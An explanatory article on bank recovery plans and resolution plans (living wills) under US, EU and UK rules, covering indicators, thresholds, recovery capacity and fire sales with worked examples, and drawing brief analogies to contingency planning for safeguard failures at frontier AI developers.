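# Bank recovery plans and living wills, and what they offer for safety failures at AI developers

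## What are recovery plans and living wills?

A recovery plan is a bank's own plan for restoring its finances under severe stress, before it has failed and while its management still runs it. A resolution plan, or living will, sets out how to wind down or restructure a bank that has failed, without a public bailout and without bringing down other firms. Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom began requiring such plans from large banks after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, when governments had to decide over single weekends whether to rescue a giant firm or let it fail.

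### Why a bank can die in days

A bank needs both capital and liquidity to stay in business. Capital is what would be left for the shareholders if the bank paid everyone it owes, so it absorbs losses. A bank without capital is insolvent, meaning it owes more than it owns. Liquidity is cash, plus whatever the bank can turn into cash at once without taking a discount. The bank uses it to pay depositors who want their money today. Without liquidity, a bank can't pay its bills, even if it is still worth something on paper.

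A shortage of cash can quickly make a bank insolvent. For example, a hypothetical bank has $10 billion in cash and $90 billion in sound long-term loans. It owes depositors $92 billion, which leaves $8 billion of capital. A rumour starts, and depositors withdraw $50 billion. The bank's cash covers the first $10 billion, and it has to raise the other $40 billion by selling loans in a hurry. If buyers will pay only 80 cents on the dollar, it must sell $50 billion of loans. That leaves $40 billion of loans against $42 billion of deposits, so the bank is insolvent even though no borrower has defaulted. Any depositor can work this out, so each has a reason to withdraw before the others do.

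Banks entered the financial crisis with historically low levels of liquid assets and too little capital to absorb their losses, as Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, said in a speech to London bankers (King 2009).

When an ordinary company becomes insolvent, it usually goes to a bankruptcy court, which stops creditors from collecting while it decides who gets what. Bank depositors cannot wait for that, so the United States puts insured banks into receivership instead. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that insures bank deposits, takes control from the shareholders and managers, sells or transfers the business, and pays claims out of what remains. *Too Scared to Use* (Zhang, 2026) compares the process to a factory assembly line, with the FDIC taking the bank on Friday evening and reopening it on Monday morning. More than 3,500 American banks have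 failed since 1933, and only five of those years had no failures.

### Lehman Brothers and the bailouts

The FDIC could take over an insured bank, but not the bank's parent company or a financial firm that had no insured deposits. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, was one of these uninsured firms. According to the agency's inspector general (FDIC OIG, 2023), so were another investment bank and a large insurer that came close to failing in the same crisis.

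*Reappraising Dodd-Frank's Living Will Regime* (Suska, 2017) describes the scale of Lehman Brothers' collapse. Lehman had $700 billion in assets, more than 7,000 legal entities, and over 900,000 derivatives positions, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Once its officials saw that failure was inevitable, they estimated that unwinding the firm might take six months with support from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. On September 14, 2008, they learned that no support was coming, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy early the next morning.

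Bankruptcy law normally stops creditors from terminating contracts and seizing assets, but derivatives were exempt, and most of Lehman's trading partners rushed to terminate theirs. Many of these contracts had no published price, so the two sides had to argue over their value. In one case, Lehman claimed it was owed $484 million, while the other party claimed Lehman owed it $217 million. Meanwhile, the Reserve Primary Fund, a $62 billion money market fund that had lent to Lehman, announced on September 16 that its investors would take losses. Savers treat such funds as nearly equivalent to cash. Investors pulled more than $300 billion out of similar funds that week, and ordinary companies lost much of the short-term credit they depend on.

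The government changed course within a day. On September 16 the Federal Reserve agreed to rescue the insurer AIG with an $85 billion loan in exchange for a 79.9 percent stake. In early October Congress authorised the Treasury to spend up to $700 billion on troubled assets. Susan Baker, an FDIC official, said in the agency's podcast *Why You Should Care About Title II* (2024) that in 2008 "we only had bad options".

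The harm from bailouts also went beyond the money lent. In a later BBC lecture, published by the Bank of England, King argued that the bigger banks became, the surer markets were that taxpayers would save them. That belief let the banks borrow cheaply and grow further. In Britain, their balance sheets grew from about half of national income to more than five times national income in a generation. On this view, markets have little reason to believe a promise never to bail out a bank again unless there is a tolerable way for the bank to fail, which the plans are supposed to provide.

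### Where the name comes from

King's speech at the Mansion House in London on June 17, 2009 does not contain the term "living will," though writers usually trace the term to it. King proposed that every regulated bank produce a plan for winding down its own activities in an orderly way, and he added that making a will "should be as much a part of good housekeeping for banks" as for anyone else. Zhang, who writes that King "supposedly" coined the term, finds members of the British Parliament using it by July 8, three weeks later.

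In medicine, a living will tells doctors how to treat a patient who can no longer speak. King's term, "will", fits a resolution plan better, because the plan deals mostly with a bank's estate after it fails. He wanted such plans because the authorities had made decisions about failing banks without knowing enough about them, and a plan would give the authorities that information in advance. In the same speech, he also suggested higher capital requirements for dangerous banks, narrower guarantees for depositors, and new legal powers to wind down large firms.

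### The two kinds of plan

| | Recovery plan | Resolution plan (living will) |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The bank | In the US, the company itself; in the EU and UK, a public resolution authority, using information from the bank |
| Who would carry it out | The bank's management and board | The company under a bankruptcy court, or a public authority that takes control |
| What it assumes | Severe stress, with the bank still able to save itself | The bank has failed, or cannot avoid failing |
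| What it contains | Warning indicators, possible actions, their estimated effects, and rules for passing decisions upward | A strategy for the failure, the money it would need, a map of vital operations, and known obstacles |

A recovery plan sets out how a bank would restore its strength under severe stress. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, has withdrawn its guidelines for these plans, and its withdrawal notice, OCC (2026), lists what they had asked for since 2016. The guidelines asked a bank to have indicators of severe stress suited to its own weaknesses, and a wide range of credible recovery options, meaning prepared actions such as selling a subsidiary or raising new capital. The bank was also to assess how each option would affect it, and to have procedures for escalating decisions to senior management or the board and for communicating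 them.

A resolution plan is much larger. The US rule, *Resolution Plans* (eCFR, 2019), applies to a company in "material financial distress", which means that its losses will use up substantially all of its capital, its debts exceed its assets, or it cannot pay what it owes in the normal course of business. The first two are failures of capital and the third is a failure of liquidity. Starting from that distress, the company must describe what it would do, how long each step would take, and what cash and capital each important subsidiary would need. It must identify its critical operations, meaning those whose interruption would threaten US financial stability, and show which legal entity runs each one. It must also list the staff, computer systems and guarantees that its parts share, and identify weaknesses in the plan and what it is doing about them. The board of directors must approve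 the plan.

Under the rule, the plan does not bind a bankruptcy court or a receiver, so the people who handle the failure may set it aside. Most of its value must therefore come from what the company changes while preparing it and what the authorities learn by reading it. The FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024) gives examples of such changes. Large banks have simplified their legal structures and signed up to an industry protocol that limits the sudden termination of derivatives, a problem Lehman faced in September 2008.

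### The main laws

In the United States, section 165(d) in Title I of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the largest bank holding companies, the parents that own banks and their sister firms, to write resolution plans. Each plan must work under ordinary insolvency law, which for the parent is the Bankruptcy Code, the same law that would apply to a failed airline.

Title II is the back-up for when ordinary bankruptcy would seriously damage financial stability. Two federal agencies or offices must recommend using it, and the Treasury Secretary then decides in consultation with the President. If the Secretary approves, the FDIC becomes receiver of the parent company, which gives it the power it lacked in 2008. For the largest US banks, the FDIC expects to use "single point of entry", in which only the parent goes into receivership. Its subsidiaries pass to a temporary "bridge" company and stay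 open to customers, while the parent's shareholders and unsecured creditors take the losses. A Treasury credit line can supply cash in the meantime, and if the proceeds of the resolution do not repay it, other financial companies must. When the FDIC described this process in April 2024, its chairman acknowledged that nobody had yet resolved a global systemically important bank, the official term for a bank whose failure could endanger the world's financial system.

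Insured banks cannot use either route, because by law the FDIC resolves them under its older receivership powers. A separate FDIC rule from 2012 therefore requires large insured banks to file their own plans. A large group may have to write two living wills, one for the parent in bankruptcy and one for the bank in receivership.

| US requirement | Who files | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Section 165(d), top tier | The eight US global systemically important banks | Every two years, alternating full and shorter targeted plans |
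| Section 165(d), middle tier | Other groups with $250 billion or more in assets (US assets, for foreign banks), and some from $100 billion with riskier profiles | Every three years, alternating full and targeted plans |
| Section 165(d), lowest tier | Foreign banks with $250 billion or more worldwide but smaller US operations | Every three years, in reduced form |
| FDIC rule, larger banks | Insured banks with $100 billion or more | Every three years with brief updates between, or every two years if the parent is in the top tier |
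| FDIC rule, smaller banks | Insured banks with $50 billion to $100 billion | Every three years, a limited informational filing, with brief updates between |

According to the Federal Reserve (2025), the eight largest US groups and 56 foreign ones submitted holding-company plans for the July 1, 2025 deadline, and 12 insured banks submitted plans under the FDIC's rule. The requirements in the two FDIC rows may change. Sullivan & Cromwell's *FDIC Proposes Revisions to Insured Depository Institution Resolution Planning Rule* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a June 2026 proposal to exempt the smaller banks and reduce what the others must file.

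The European Union's Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive of 2014 divides the work differently. Each bank writes its own recovery plan and sends it to its supervisor, but a resolution authority writes the resolution plan. For the largest banks in the euro area, that authority is the Single Resolution Board in Brussels. The directive covers banks of every size and requires both plans to be updated at least yearly, though authorities may ask less of small and simple banks. It also gives authorities the power of "bail-in", which means cancelling a failed bank's shares and writing down its debts or turning them into new shares, so that investors pay for the rescue.

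Britain had started earlier, with the Banking Act 2009, which gave the Bank of England resolution powers. King said the lack of these powers had hampered the authorities when the mortgage lender Northern Rock failed. The Bank used them on a building society in March 2009. The UK later wrote the EU directive into its own law and kept the directive's division of labour after leaving the EU. Banks, building societies and the largest investment firms write recovery plans under the rules of the Prudential Regulation Authority, which is part of the Bank of England, and the Bank writes the resolution plans.

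### Taking failure as given

Regulators also run stress tests, which estimate whether a bank's capital would last through a hypothetical recession. A living will covers what happens if the bank fails anyway. Under the US rule, even a company that passes the test comfortably must allow for the possibility that it fails under the "severely adverse" economic conditions that the Federal Reserve supplies for stress tests, and it may not count on extraordinary government support to prevent the failure.

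Banks may not be able to write these plans well. Even Suska, who defends living wills, concedes that no bank this complex can write a bankruptcy plan in advance that someone could simply follow in a crisis. The full plans reportedly run to tens of thousands of pages, JPMorgan claimed to have more than a thousand employees working on its own, and regulators rejected many of the early ones as unrealistic. Suska makes the more modest argument that writing the plans forces executives and regulators to examine parts of the firm they would otherwise leave alone.

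The same idea appeals to people who worry about frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Tests before release check whether a model's safeguards will hold, much as a stress test checks whether a bank's capital will last. After a good result, nobody has a reason to work out who would withdraw the model if the safeguards failed anyway, or what its users would do immediately afterward. A plan that assumed the safeguards had failed would make the developer answer those questions in advance.

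## When does a bank activate its recovery plan?

A bank activates its recovery plan when its management decides to. Under European rules, each bank chooses recovery indicators, such as its capital ratio, and sets a threshold for each. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the plan does not start automatically, but management must decide whether to use it and tell the bank's supervisor what it decided.

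The European Banking Authority (EBA) writes common rules for bank supervision across the EU. The EBA's *Guidelines on recovery plan indicators under Article 9 of Directive 2014/59/EU* (2021) cover which indicators a bank should have and what should happen when one is breached. They took effect in February 2022 and replaced a 2015 version, under which indicators had often triggered too late.

### What banks measure

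The guidelines divide indicators into six categories. Every bank must cover the first four in this table, but it can leave out the last two if it convinces its supervisor that they are irrelevant to its business.

| Category | Minimum list |
|---|---|
| Capital | Common Equity Tier 1 ratio; total capital ratio; leverage ratio; capital and debt available to absorb losses in a resolution |
| Liquidity | Liquidity coverage ratio; net stable funding ratio; unpledged assets that the central bank accepts as collateral; overall liquidity position |
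| Profitability | Return on assets or return on equity; significant operational losses |
| Asset quality | Growth of non-performing loans; provisions as a share of those loans |
| Market | Rating downgrade or negative review; cost of insuring against the bank's default; share price |
| Macroeconomic | Changes in GDP; cost of insuring against a government's default |

The Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1) ratio is a bank's best-quality capital, mainly shareholders' money, divided by its assets weighted for risk, so a risky loan counts for more than a government bond. The liquidity coverage ratio is the bank's cash and easily sold assets divided by the net cash outflow it would expect over 30 days of stress. At 100%, the bank could just cover that outflow.

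A bank may drop an item from the list if it explains why the item is irrelevant, and where possible it should replace it with another from the same category. The EBA also expects banks to watch whatever else is most likely to hurt them. For instance, a bank that lends heavily to shipping companies might track the shipping industry.

The 2021 guidelines added three indicators. One is the capital and debt that the authorities could write down if the bank failed, which EU law by then required banks to hold. Another is the stock of assets that the bank could still pledge to the central bank for cash, which had proved useful in recent crises. The third is the overall liquidity position, which includes sources of cash that the coverage ratio leaves out, such as committed credit lines. The EBA removed the cost of wholesale funding, the price a bank pays to borrow from professional investors and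 other banks, because many banks hardly borrow that way. It remains on a list of optional indicators.

### How high to set the threshold

A threshold set at the legal minimum comes too late, because by then the supervisor can already intervene and investors may have lost confidence. EU banks must meet a capital requirement, part of which the supervisor sets for each bank, and hold buffers on top of it. A bank that dips into its buffers is still above the minimum, but the law automatically restricts its dividends and bonuses. Under the guidelines, the capital threshold should normally be set above the buffers. A bank may set it within the buffers only if it shows that its recovery options would still work with the buffers partly or wholly used up. The threshold for the liquidity coverage ratio should be above the legal minimum of 100%.

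Some banks need to set their recovery thresholds further above the capital requirement than others. A bank needs an earlier warning if it has few recovery options or if its options are slow, such as a sale that needs approval from regulators in several countries. Some options also get worse with waiting. For example, new shares are harder to sell the closer a bank comes to breaching its capital requirement. A bank that depends on a single line of business should also allow for the possibility that it will deteriorate faster than a diversified one. The EBA also asks for a "traffic light" system, with earlier warning levels that show the board when a threshold is getting close.

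Some banks and industry bodies objected to thresholds this high when the EBA consulted them. They argued that buffers are meant for bad times and that banks should be able to use them without notifying the supervisor. The EBA replied that a bank running on its buffers is at higher risk and should be more vigilant, and that crossing a threshold only obliges the bank to consider whether to act. Two respondents also wanted thresholds to fall when supervisors temporarily relax regulatory requirements, as they did during the Covid-19 pandemic. The EBA refused to make that automatic because relaxing a rule does not make a bank any safer.

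Early plans fell well short of this standard. The EBA's *Recovery Planning Comparative Report on Governance Arrangements and Recovery Indicators* (2016) reviewed plans that 26 cross-border banking groups from 12 countries had submitted in 2015. More than half set the CET1 threshold at or below the bank's own capital requirement, which left no time to act before the bank reached that requirement. Just under a third set it higher, by between 0.3 and 4 percentage points, with an average of a little over two. Of the sixteen plans that used the liquidity coverage ratio as an indicator, nearly 40% set the threshold at or below the legal minimum, which was then 70%. Some thresholds were too low because banks had written their plans before supervisors updated their requirements, but a few banks had deliberately chosen the regulatory minimum.

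Thresholds look better in later plans. The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. Its *Benchmarking of Recovery Plans (cycle 2018/19)* covers 85 plans and reports that the share of banks with a CET1 threshold above the buffers rose from 67% to 82% in a year. The edition for the following cycle covers 93 banks and reports a share of 80%. None of the 93 had a threshold at or below its requirement. The ECB's sample and definitions differ from the EBA's, so the two sets of figures do not form a single trend.

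Even a high threshold may be badly chosen if it doesn't reflect the bank's recovery capacity, which is the total improvement the bank could obtain from its usable options. A bank with little capacity needs more warning, so it should set its capital threshold further above the regulatory minimum. The ECB's *Report on recovery plans* (2018) found no correlation between banks' recovery capacity and how far above the minimum they had set their thresholds.

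### What happens after a breach

Within one business day of a breach, the bank must alert its management body, meaning the board and the executives who run the bank. It must notify the supervisor within one further business day. The management body then assesses the situation, decides whether to act, and promptly reports its decision. The guidelines do not set a number of days for that decision, but EU rules require each plan to contain its own time limit.

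If the bank decides to act, it sends the supervisor a list of feasible options and a timetable for fixing the breach. If it decides not to act, it must explain why and, where appropriate, show how the indicator can return to normal without recovery measures. The ECB has published a model agenda for a board's first crisis meeting, based on what several banks already do. It includes an item for recording the decision and the reasons for it in the minutes, whether or not the board activates the plan. A board that follows this agenda and decides to wait leaves a written record that it knew about the problem and why it thought waiting was safe.

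The bank makes the final decision on whether to activate its plan, but the supervisor checks that the bank escalated the breach on time, that people of the right rank discussed it, and that their reasoning is sound. The supervisor can also ask for the full set of indicators every month, or more often in a crisis.

The EBA rejected automatic activation because a breach does not always mean that the bank's condition has worsened. A bank's share price can fall because investors are selling all bank shares, and a sound bank that sold a good subsidiary in response would be worse off. Even when the bank's condition has worsened, the right response depends on the cause, since a bank short of cash needs different options from one short of capital. Discretion also makes banks more willing to accept high thresholds. If every breach forced a sale, they would push for thresholds as low as possible. The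 Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, had taken the same position in *Recovery and Resolution Planning for Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2013), where a trigger prompts senior managers to consider recovery actions.

A bank may also activate its plan when no indicator has crossed a threshold. The ECB recommends that banks allow for an "expert call", in which someone starts the escalation on judgement alone, because even a comprehensive set of indicators misses some problems.

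Discretion is risky because the people who decide have a lot to lose from admitting that the bank is in trouble. Selling a division or issuing shares at a low price signals to the market that something is wrong, and executives may lose their jobs as a result. They can usually find a reason to wait another quarter. The guidelines counter this temptation only by requiring written reasons, which a supervisor reads. If the supervisor accepts weak reasons, there is little else to stop a board from waiting too long.

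Many of the plans that the EBA reviewed in 2016 were vague about who would do what. Most had no definite time frame for escalation. About a third did not identify the person or function that would take part in the decision, and some stated only that the bank would "highly probably" set up a special committee. In others, a breach led to little more than closer monitoring. Banks often planned to notify the supervisor only once they had started recovery. A few avoided this vagueness by giving each indicator an owner who watches it and must start the escalation if it crosses the threshold. The EBA introduced the two one-day deadlines in the 2021 guidelines because it worried that some banks would otherwise wait too long before telling anyone.

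### How much time a threshold buys

This example uses an invented bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, so each €1 billion of capital adds one percentage point to its CET1 ratio. Its legal minimum is 8%, and its buffers extend from there to 11%. It has set its recovery threshold at 12% and its early-warning level at 13%. The bank starts at 14%, and bad loans then lower its ratio by one point every quarter (13 weeks).

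| Level | CET1 ratio | Week reached | Weeks left before entering the buffers | Weeks left before the legal minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 14% | 0 | 39 | 78 |
| Early-warning level | 13% | 13 | 26 | 65 |
| Recovery threshold | 12% | 26 | 13 | 52 |
| Top of the buffers | 11% | 39 | 0 | 39 |
| Legal minimum | 8% | 78 | – | 0 |

Suppose the bank's best option is to sell a subsidiary, which takes 40 weeks. If the board decides to sell as soon as the ratio reaches 12%, the sale closes in week 66, when the ratio is just under 9%. The bank has used much of its buffers by then but is still above the legal minimum. With a threshold of 10%, the board would start in week 52 and finish in week 92, 14 weeks after the ratio falls below the minimum. A threshold only 0.3 points above the minimum, the narrowest gap in the EBA's 2016 review, would leave about four weeks before the ratio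 reached the minimum.

The speed of the losses matters as much as the threshold. If the bank lost two points a quarter instead of one, it would have only 26 weeks between the 12% threshold and the legal minimum, and the sale would come too late. Even deciding to sell at the early-warning level would be too late, because the bank would then have less than 33 weeks.

Now suppose the loans are fine but depositors get nervous. The bank has €100 billion of deposits and expects to lose 10% of them, or €10 billion, over 30 days of stress. It holds €12 billion of liquid assets, so its liquidity coverage ratio is 120%. Its recovery threshold is 110%. If depositors withdraw money at the expected pace, the ratio crosses the threshold on the fourth day, and the bank then has about 33 days before its liquid assets run out. If they withdraw €2 billion an hour, the ratio crosses the threshold after about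 34 minutes, and the liquid assets run out less than five and a half hours later.

The guidelines give the bank one business day to alert its board and another to notify its supervisor. In the fast run, the bank could run out of cash before the first day ends. Its CET1 ratio would stay at 14% until it began selling loans at a loss, so every capital indicator would look healthy.

Some real runs have been faster than this invented one. According to the ECB, Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank that failed in March 2023, had an outflow of 85% of its deposits in two days. Regulators based the liquidity coverage ratio on a 30-day period in which a bank loses 5% to 10% of ordinary retail deposits and 40% of those from non-financial companies, and they did not design it to cover every run. Credit Suisse lost deposits more slowly, 21% over 90 days, and a two-day escalation procedure can still be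 useful at that pace.

### Slow indicators and fast ones

Profitability indicators are slow because they come from a bank's accounts. A quarterly return on equity covers the previous three months, and the bank then needs time to calculate it. Measures of bad loans also lag, since a loan usually counts as non-performing only after the borrower has been behind on payments for about three months. The EBA acknowledges that capital indicators can also leave less time to react than other types, and recommends that banks add projections of their future capital.

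The pandemic showed how slow some indicators were. In July 2020 forecasters thought the euro area's economy had shrunk by more than 12% in the second quarter, by far the largest fall in the EU's history. Yet by August 31 only 28% of the large banks under ECB supervision had reported a breach of a macroeconomic indicator, according to the ECB's *COVID-19 exposes weaknesses in banks’ recovery plans* (2021). The ECB concluded that these indicators were too backward-looking. It made the same criticism of some market indicators, such as rating downgrades, which happen only after an agency has reached a judgement.

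Other market indicators move within minutes, but a bank can make them useless by choosing the wrong comparison. Some banks in the EBA's 2016 sample compared the cost of insuring against their own default with the cost for their peers. In a system-wide crisis, the cost rises for every bank at once, so the difference may hardly change.

Slow indicators are still useful. A bank that earns little for several years has less profit to absorb future losses, and a falling return on equity can reveal this while the board still has time to sell a business on decent terms. The ECB would like banks to add more forward-looking indicators, but in 2018 it found that few had. A bank with many foreign-currency mortgages, for example, could track the exchange rate, which would move before borrowers started to miss payments.

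A fast run calls for indicators that give earlier warning. Once the outflow crosses a threshold, the bank has time only for actions it has already prepared, such as borrowing from the central bank against collateral it has lined up. More useful indicators track conditions that make a run dangerous and build up over months, such as heavy reliance on a few large depositors (listed as concentration of funding among the EBA's optional indicators) and a shrinking stock of assets to pledge. The same reasoning would apply to an AI model that could do serious damage within hours.

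### Late alarms and false alarms

Banks have tended to worry more about false alarms than about late ones. According to the EBA's 2016 review, this was one reason some banks left out whole categories of indicators or used them only as early-warning signals that could not start the escalation. Some required two or more indicators to stay in breach for two or three months or quarters in a row before recovery could begin. If the invented bank above waited for a second quarterly breach of its capital threshold, it would use up all 13 weeks it had before entering its buffers.

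More indicators mean more false alarms. According to the ECB, banks used an average of about 14 indicators in their 2017 plans and 22 in their 2019 plans. If each indicator had a 2% chance of crossing its threshold for no good reason in any quarter, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in a quarter would be 1 − 0.98¹⁴, or about 25%, with 14 indicators. With 22, it would be about 36%, or a false alarm roughly every nine months. Real indicators tend to move together, so the true figure would probably be lower, but a board that met this often because of false alarms might stop taking the meetings seriously.

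When the EBA consulted on its guidelines, several banks and industry groups suggested reducing the noise by giving capital and liquidity breaches more weight than others. They also argued that a fall in GDP should not trigger an automatic notice, since a bank can do little about GDP. The EBA answered that the law contains no such ranking and that an indicator outside the bank's control can still signal danger. That is true, but a bank could rank its indicators and still use the weaker ones. Breaches of those could lead to a quicker, lower-level review, while the full board would review breaches of indicators that threaten the bank directly.

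A late alarm is usually worse than a false one, because it can leave the bank without the options that would have saved it. A false alarm leads to a meeting, a written explanation and some loss of credibility with the board. This favours setting thresholds early, as long as a breach leads to a decision and not to an automatic sale. Banks can also test their choices against history, as the ECB suggests, by checking how quickly each indicator would have signalled past periods of stress. Running the same test on calm years would show how often each indicator would have raised a false alarm.

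## Do recovery options work when every bank needs them?

Most recovery options work much less well when every bank needs them at once. A bank that gets into trouble alone can sell shares to investors or a subsidiary to a competitor. In system-wide stress, when a shock hits many firms at once, investors may have stopped buying and competitors may be trying to sell subsidiaries too. In a test based on the pandemic, the ECB assumed that banks could do neither, and the extra capital projected in their plans fell by 60% on average.

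### The usual options

A bank can raise its CET1 ratio by adding capital or by shrinking its risk-weighted assets. Other options bring in cash but leave capital unchanged. The EBA's *Comparative report on recovery options* (2017) looked at the plans that 23 cross-border banking groups submitted in late 2016. The plans had between 8 and 56 options. Selling subsidiaries and selling shares to the public each appeared in all but one plan. The times for those two options in the table below are the banks' own estimates.

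| Option | What it yields | How long it takes | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling new shares | Capital and cash | 1 to 8 months, usually no more than 4 | Investors, who expect a discount; often the approval of existing shareholders |
| Selling a subsidiary | Cash and fewer risk-weighted assets, plus capital if the price is high enough | 1 to 36 months, usually under 12 | A buyer with funds; approval from regulators in each country involved |
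| Selling a loan portfolio | Cash and fewer risk-weighted assets, minus any loss on the sale | Depends on how easily the loans trade | Buyers who can check the loans; contracts that allow a transfer |
| Cutting new lending | Fewer risk-weighted assets | Gradual, as borrowers repay old loans | No approval, though customers may leave |
| Stopping dividends and bonuses | Capital that would otherwise leave the bank | Takes effect at the next payment date | Employment contracts that allow it |
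| Borrowing against collateral | Cash, but no capital | Days, if the collateral is ready | A central bank or private lender that accepts the collateral |

Selling a subsidiary is slow partly because it often shares computer systems and staff with the rest of the group. The seller may have to keep providing them until the buyer has replaced them with its own. Competition law can also rule out some of the most obvious buyers.

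### How a bank calculates its recovery capacity

Recovery capacity depends on the scenario, because it counts only the options that remain usable together. Banks used to calculate it in many different ways, and some left it out of their plans. The EBA's *Guidelines on overall recovery capacity in recovery planning* (2023) set out four steps:

1. For each scenario, the bank selects the options that would be available and leaves out any that would probably fail.
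2. It removes or reduces options that get in each other's way. For example, a bank can't sell a loan portfolio and also securitise it, which means bundling the loans and selling investors a claim on the payments. A small team of specialists may also be unable to prepare several deals at once.
3. It adds up the effects that would arrive in time, starting from the indicator breach that makes it act. The limit is 18 months for capital and 6 months for liquidity.
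4. It repeats the calculation for the other scenarios and reports the highest and lowest results as a range.

The EBA first proposed a 12-month limit for capital, but extended it because selling a business can take longer. Each scenario must also be severe enough that the bank would fall below its capital or liquidity requirement if it did nothing, with rare exceptions for very well-capitalised banks.

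The invented bank from the previous section has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a legal minimum of 8%, buffers up to 11% and a recovery threshold of 12%. Its ratio has just fallen to 12%, and its plan has seven options. The table gives their effects in percentage points of CET1. For simplicity it adds them up, but a real bank should calculate each effect from the balance sheet that earlier options would leave.

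| Option | Time needed | On paper | Bank in trouble alone | System-wide stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell new shares | 4 months | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Sell the insurance subsidiary | 12 months | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Sell the foreign subsidiary | 24 months | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sell €10 billion of corporate loans | 2 months | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Securitise the same loans | 6 months | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop dividends and bonuses | 12 months | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
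| Cut new lending | 18 months | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **Total** | | **10.0** | **7.4** | **1.4** |

The recovery options are worth 10 points on paper. If the bank is in trouble alone, they are worth 7.4 points, because selling the foreign subsidiary would take too long, the bank could not securitise loans it had already sold, and those loans would sell for a slightly lower price.

In system-wide stress, investors won't buy the bank's shares and nobody bids for its insurance subsidiary, which removes another 4.5 points of recovery capacity. The loans sell at a steep discount, and profits halve, so stopping dividends saves less. The bank's recovery capacity is now 1.4 points.

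Suppose the crisis would cut the bank's ratio by 4.5 points, to 7.5%, if the bank did nothing. Euro area banks as a whole lost slightly less, 4 points, in the adverse scenario of the ECB's 2025 stress test, according to Finadium's *ECB stress test shows banks face €628bn losses from severe shock*. With 7.4 points of recovery capacity, the bank would recover to 14.9%. With 1.4 points, it would reach only 8.9%, which is above the legal minimum but well inside its buffers.

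Under the EBA's guidelines, supervisors score a bank's capacity as "satisfactory" if it would lift the bank back above its recovery thresholds, and "weak" if the bank would still fall short of its requirements plus buffers. The invented bank's capacity is satisfactory in one scenario and weak in the other. In such cases the supervisor uses judgement to decide the score, taking into account how severe the scenarios are.

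### Why the options shrink together

Each bank writes its plan separately, so nobody has to check whether the plans could all work at the same time. A natural buyer for a bank's subsidiary is another bank in the same business. If both run short of capital in the same crisis, each may be counting on the other to buy. The ECB found in 2018 that 28 banks each assumed they could sell seven or more subsidiaries at once. If all 28 tried this in one crisis, they would put at least 196 businesses up for sale. An AI developer that planned to move its customers to a competitor's model would face a similar problem if the competitor's model had the same fault.

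Loans and bonds have the same problem, and economists have a simple way to estimate its size. Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar (2015), in *Vulnerable banks*, modelled fire sales, which are forced sales that push down the price of what the seller is selling. The model starts with a loss. A bank that wants to restore its old ratio of debt to equity, without raising new capital, has to sell assets and repay debt:

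Sales by one bank = (debt ÷ equity) × loss

For example, a bank with €100 billion of debt and €10 billion of equity loses €1 billion. It now has €9 billion of equity, which supports only €90 billion of debt at the old ratio, so it must sell €10 billion of assets. The price then falls in proportion to what all banks sell:

Price fall = price impact × total sales by all banks

How far sales push down the price depends on how much money outside buyers have and what else they could do with it. Suppose the price of corporate loans falls by 1% for every €10 billion sold. If ten banks each sell €10 billion, it falls by 10%.

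A lower price can cancel the benefit of selling. A sale raises a bank's CET1 ratio only if the discount is smaller than the ratio multiplied by the loans' risk weight. The invented bank has a ratio of 12% and loans with a 100% risk weight, so its limit is a 12% discount. If the risk weight were 50%, the limit would be 6%. With ten sellers, the discount is 10% and the bank's ratio rises by 0.2 percentage points, as the table above shows.

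The bank also loses money on the loans it keeps. Suppose it holds €20 billion of these loans, values them all at market prices and plans to sell half. The next table shows where its CET1 ratio would end up, starting from 12%.

| | No other bank sells | Nine other banks sell €10 billion each |
|---|---|---|
| The bank sells €10 billion | 13.1% | 11.2% |
| The bank sells nothing | 12.0% | 10.4% |

This bank is better off selling whatever the other banks do. But if all ten sell, each ends up at 11.2%, below the 12% it would have kept if none had sold. Each of the ten plans would look sensible to a supervisor who read it without the other nine.

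The real effect could be smaller or larger. Greenwood and colleagues assume that banks sell a little of everything they own, without considering whether selling will help. A real bank might sell its most liquid assets first, or recognise losses on its loans slowly. They also simplify by assuming that prices fall in proportion to the amount sold. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size, because a limited pool of buyers will pay less when more is for sale.

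The model also distinguishes a bank's vulnerability from its "systemicness", meaning how much its sales would hurt other banks. A small bank with a lot of debt may be vulnerable to other banks' sales without doing them much harm. Greenwood and colleagues applied the model to European banks in the debt crisis of 2010–2011 and found that modest capital injections into the most systemic banks could cut the system's vulnerability by more than half, while merging the most exposed banks would have done little to reduce it. Duarte and Eisenbach (2015), in *Fire Sale Spillovers*, used the same approach to track the risk among American banks and securities dealers over time.

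A bank can cut lending without finding a buyer, so this option kept its full value in the invented bank's plan. But it shifts the burden to borrowers. The ECB paper *Macroprudential stress test of the euro area banking system* (2019) simulated a recession in which banks could react. Banks that fell short of their capital requirements cut lending more than the others, and a large share of banks reduced their lending, especially to companies. A company that cannot renew its loan may default on what it owes to another bank, so this option can also make the crisis worse when many banks use it.

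### What supervisors found in real plans

Banks' early estimates were very optimistic. In their 2017 plans, large euro area banks estimated that they could raise their CET1 ratio by an average of 13 percentage points within a year, according to the ECB. That meant adding nearly as much CET1 capital as they already had. They also expected to raise their liquidity coverage ratio by 220 points.

The EBA's comparison of 23 groups helps explain such figures. Almost half the plans gave very little detail to support their calculations. Some estimated only what a subsidiary would sell for in normal times, or applied the same discount to quite different subsidiaries. Only about half discussed who might buy the businesses for sale and whether those buyers would still be available in a severe crisis. Around half had options for rescuing individual subsidiaries, but these options almost always consisted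 of money from the parent, which might also be in trouble.

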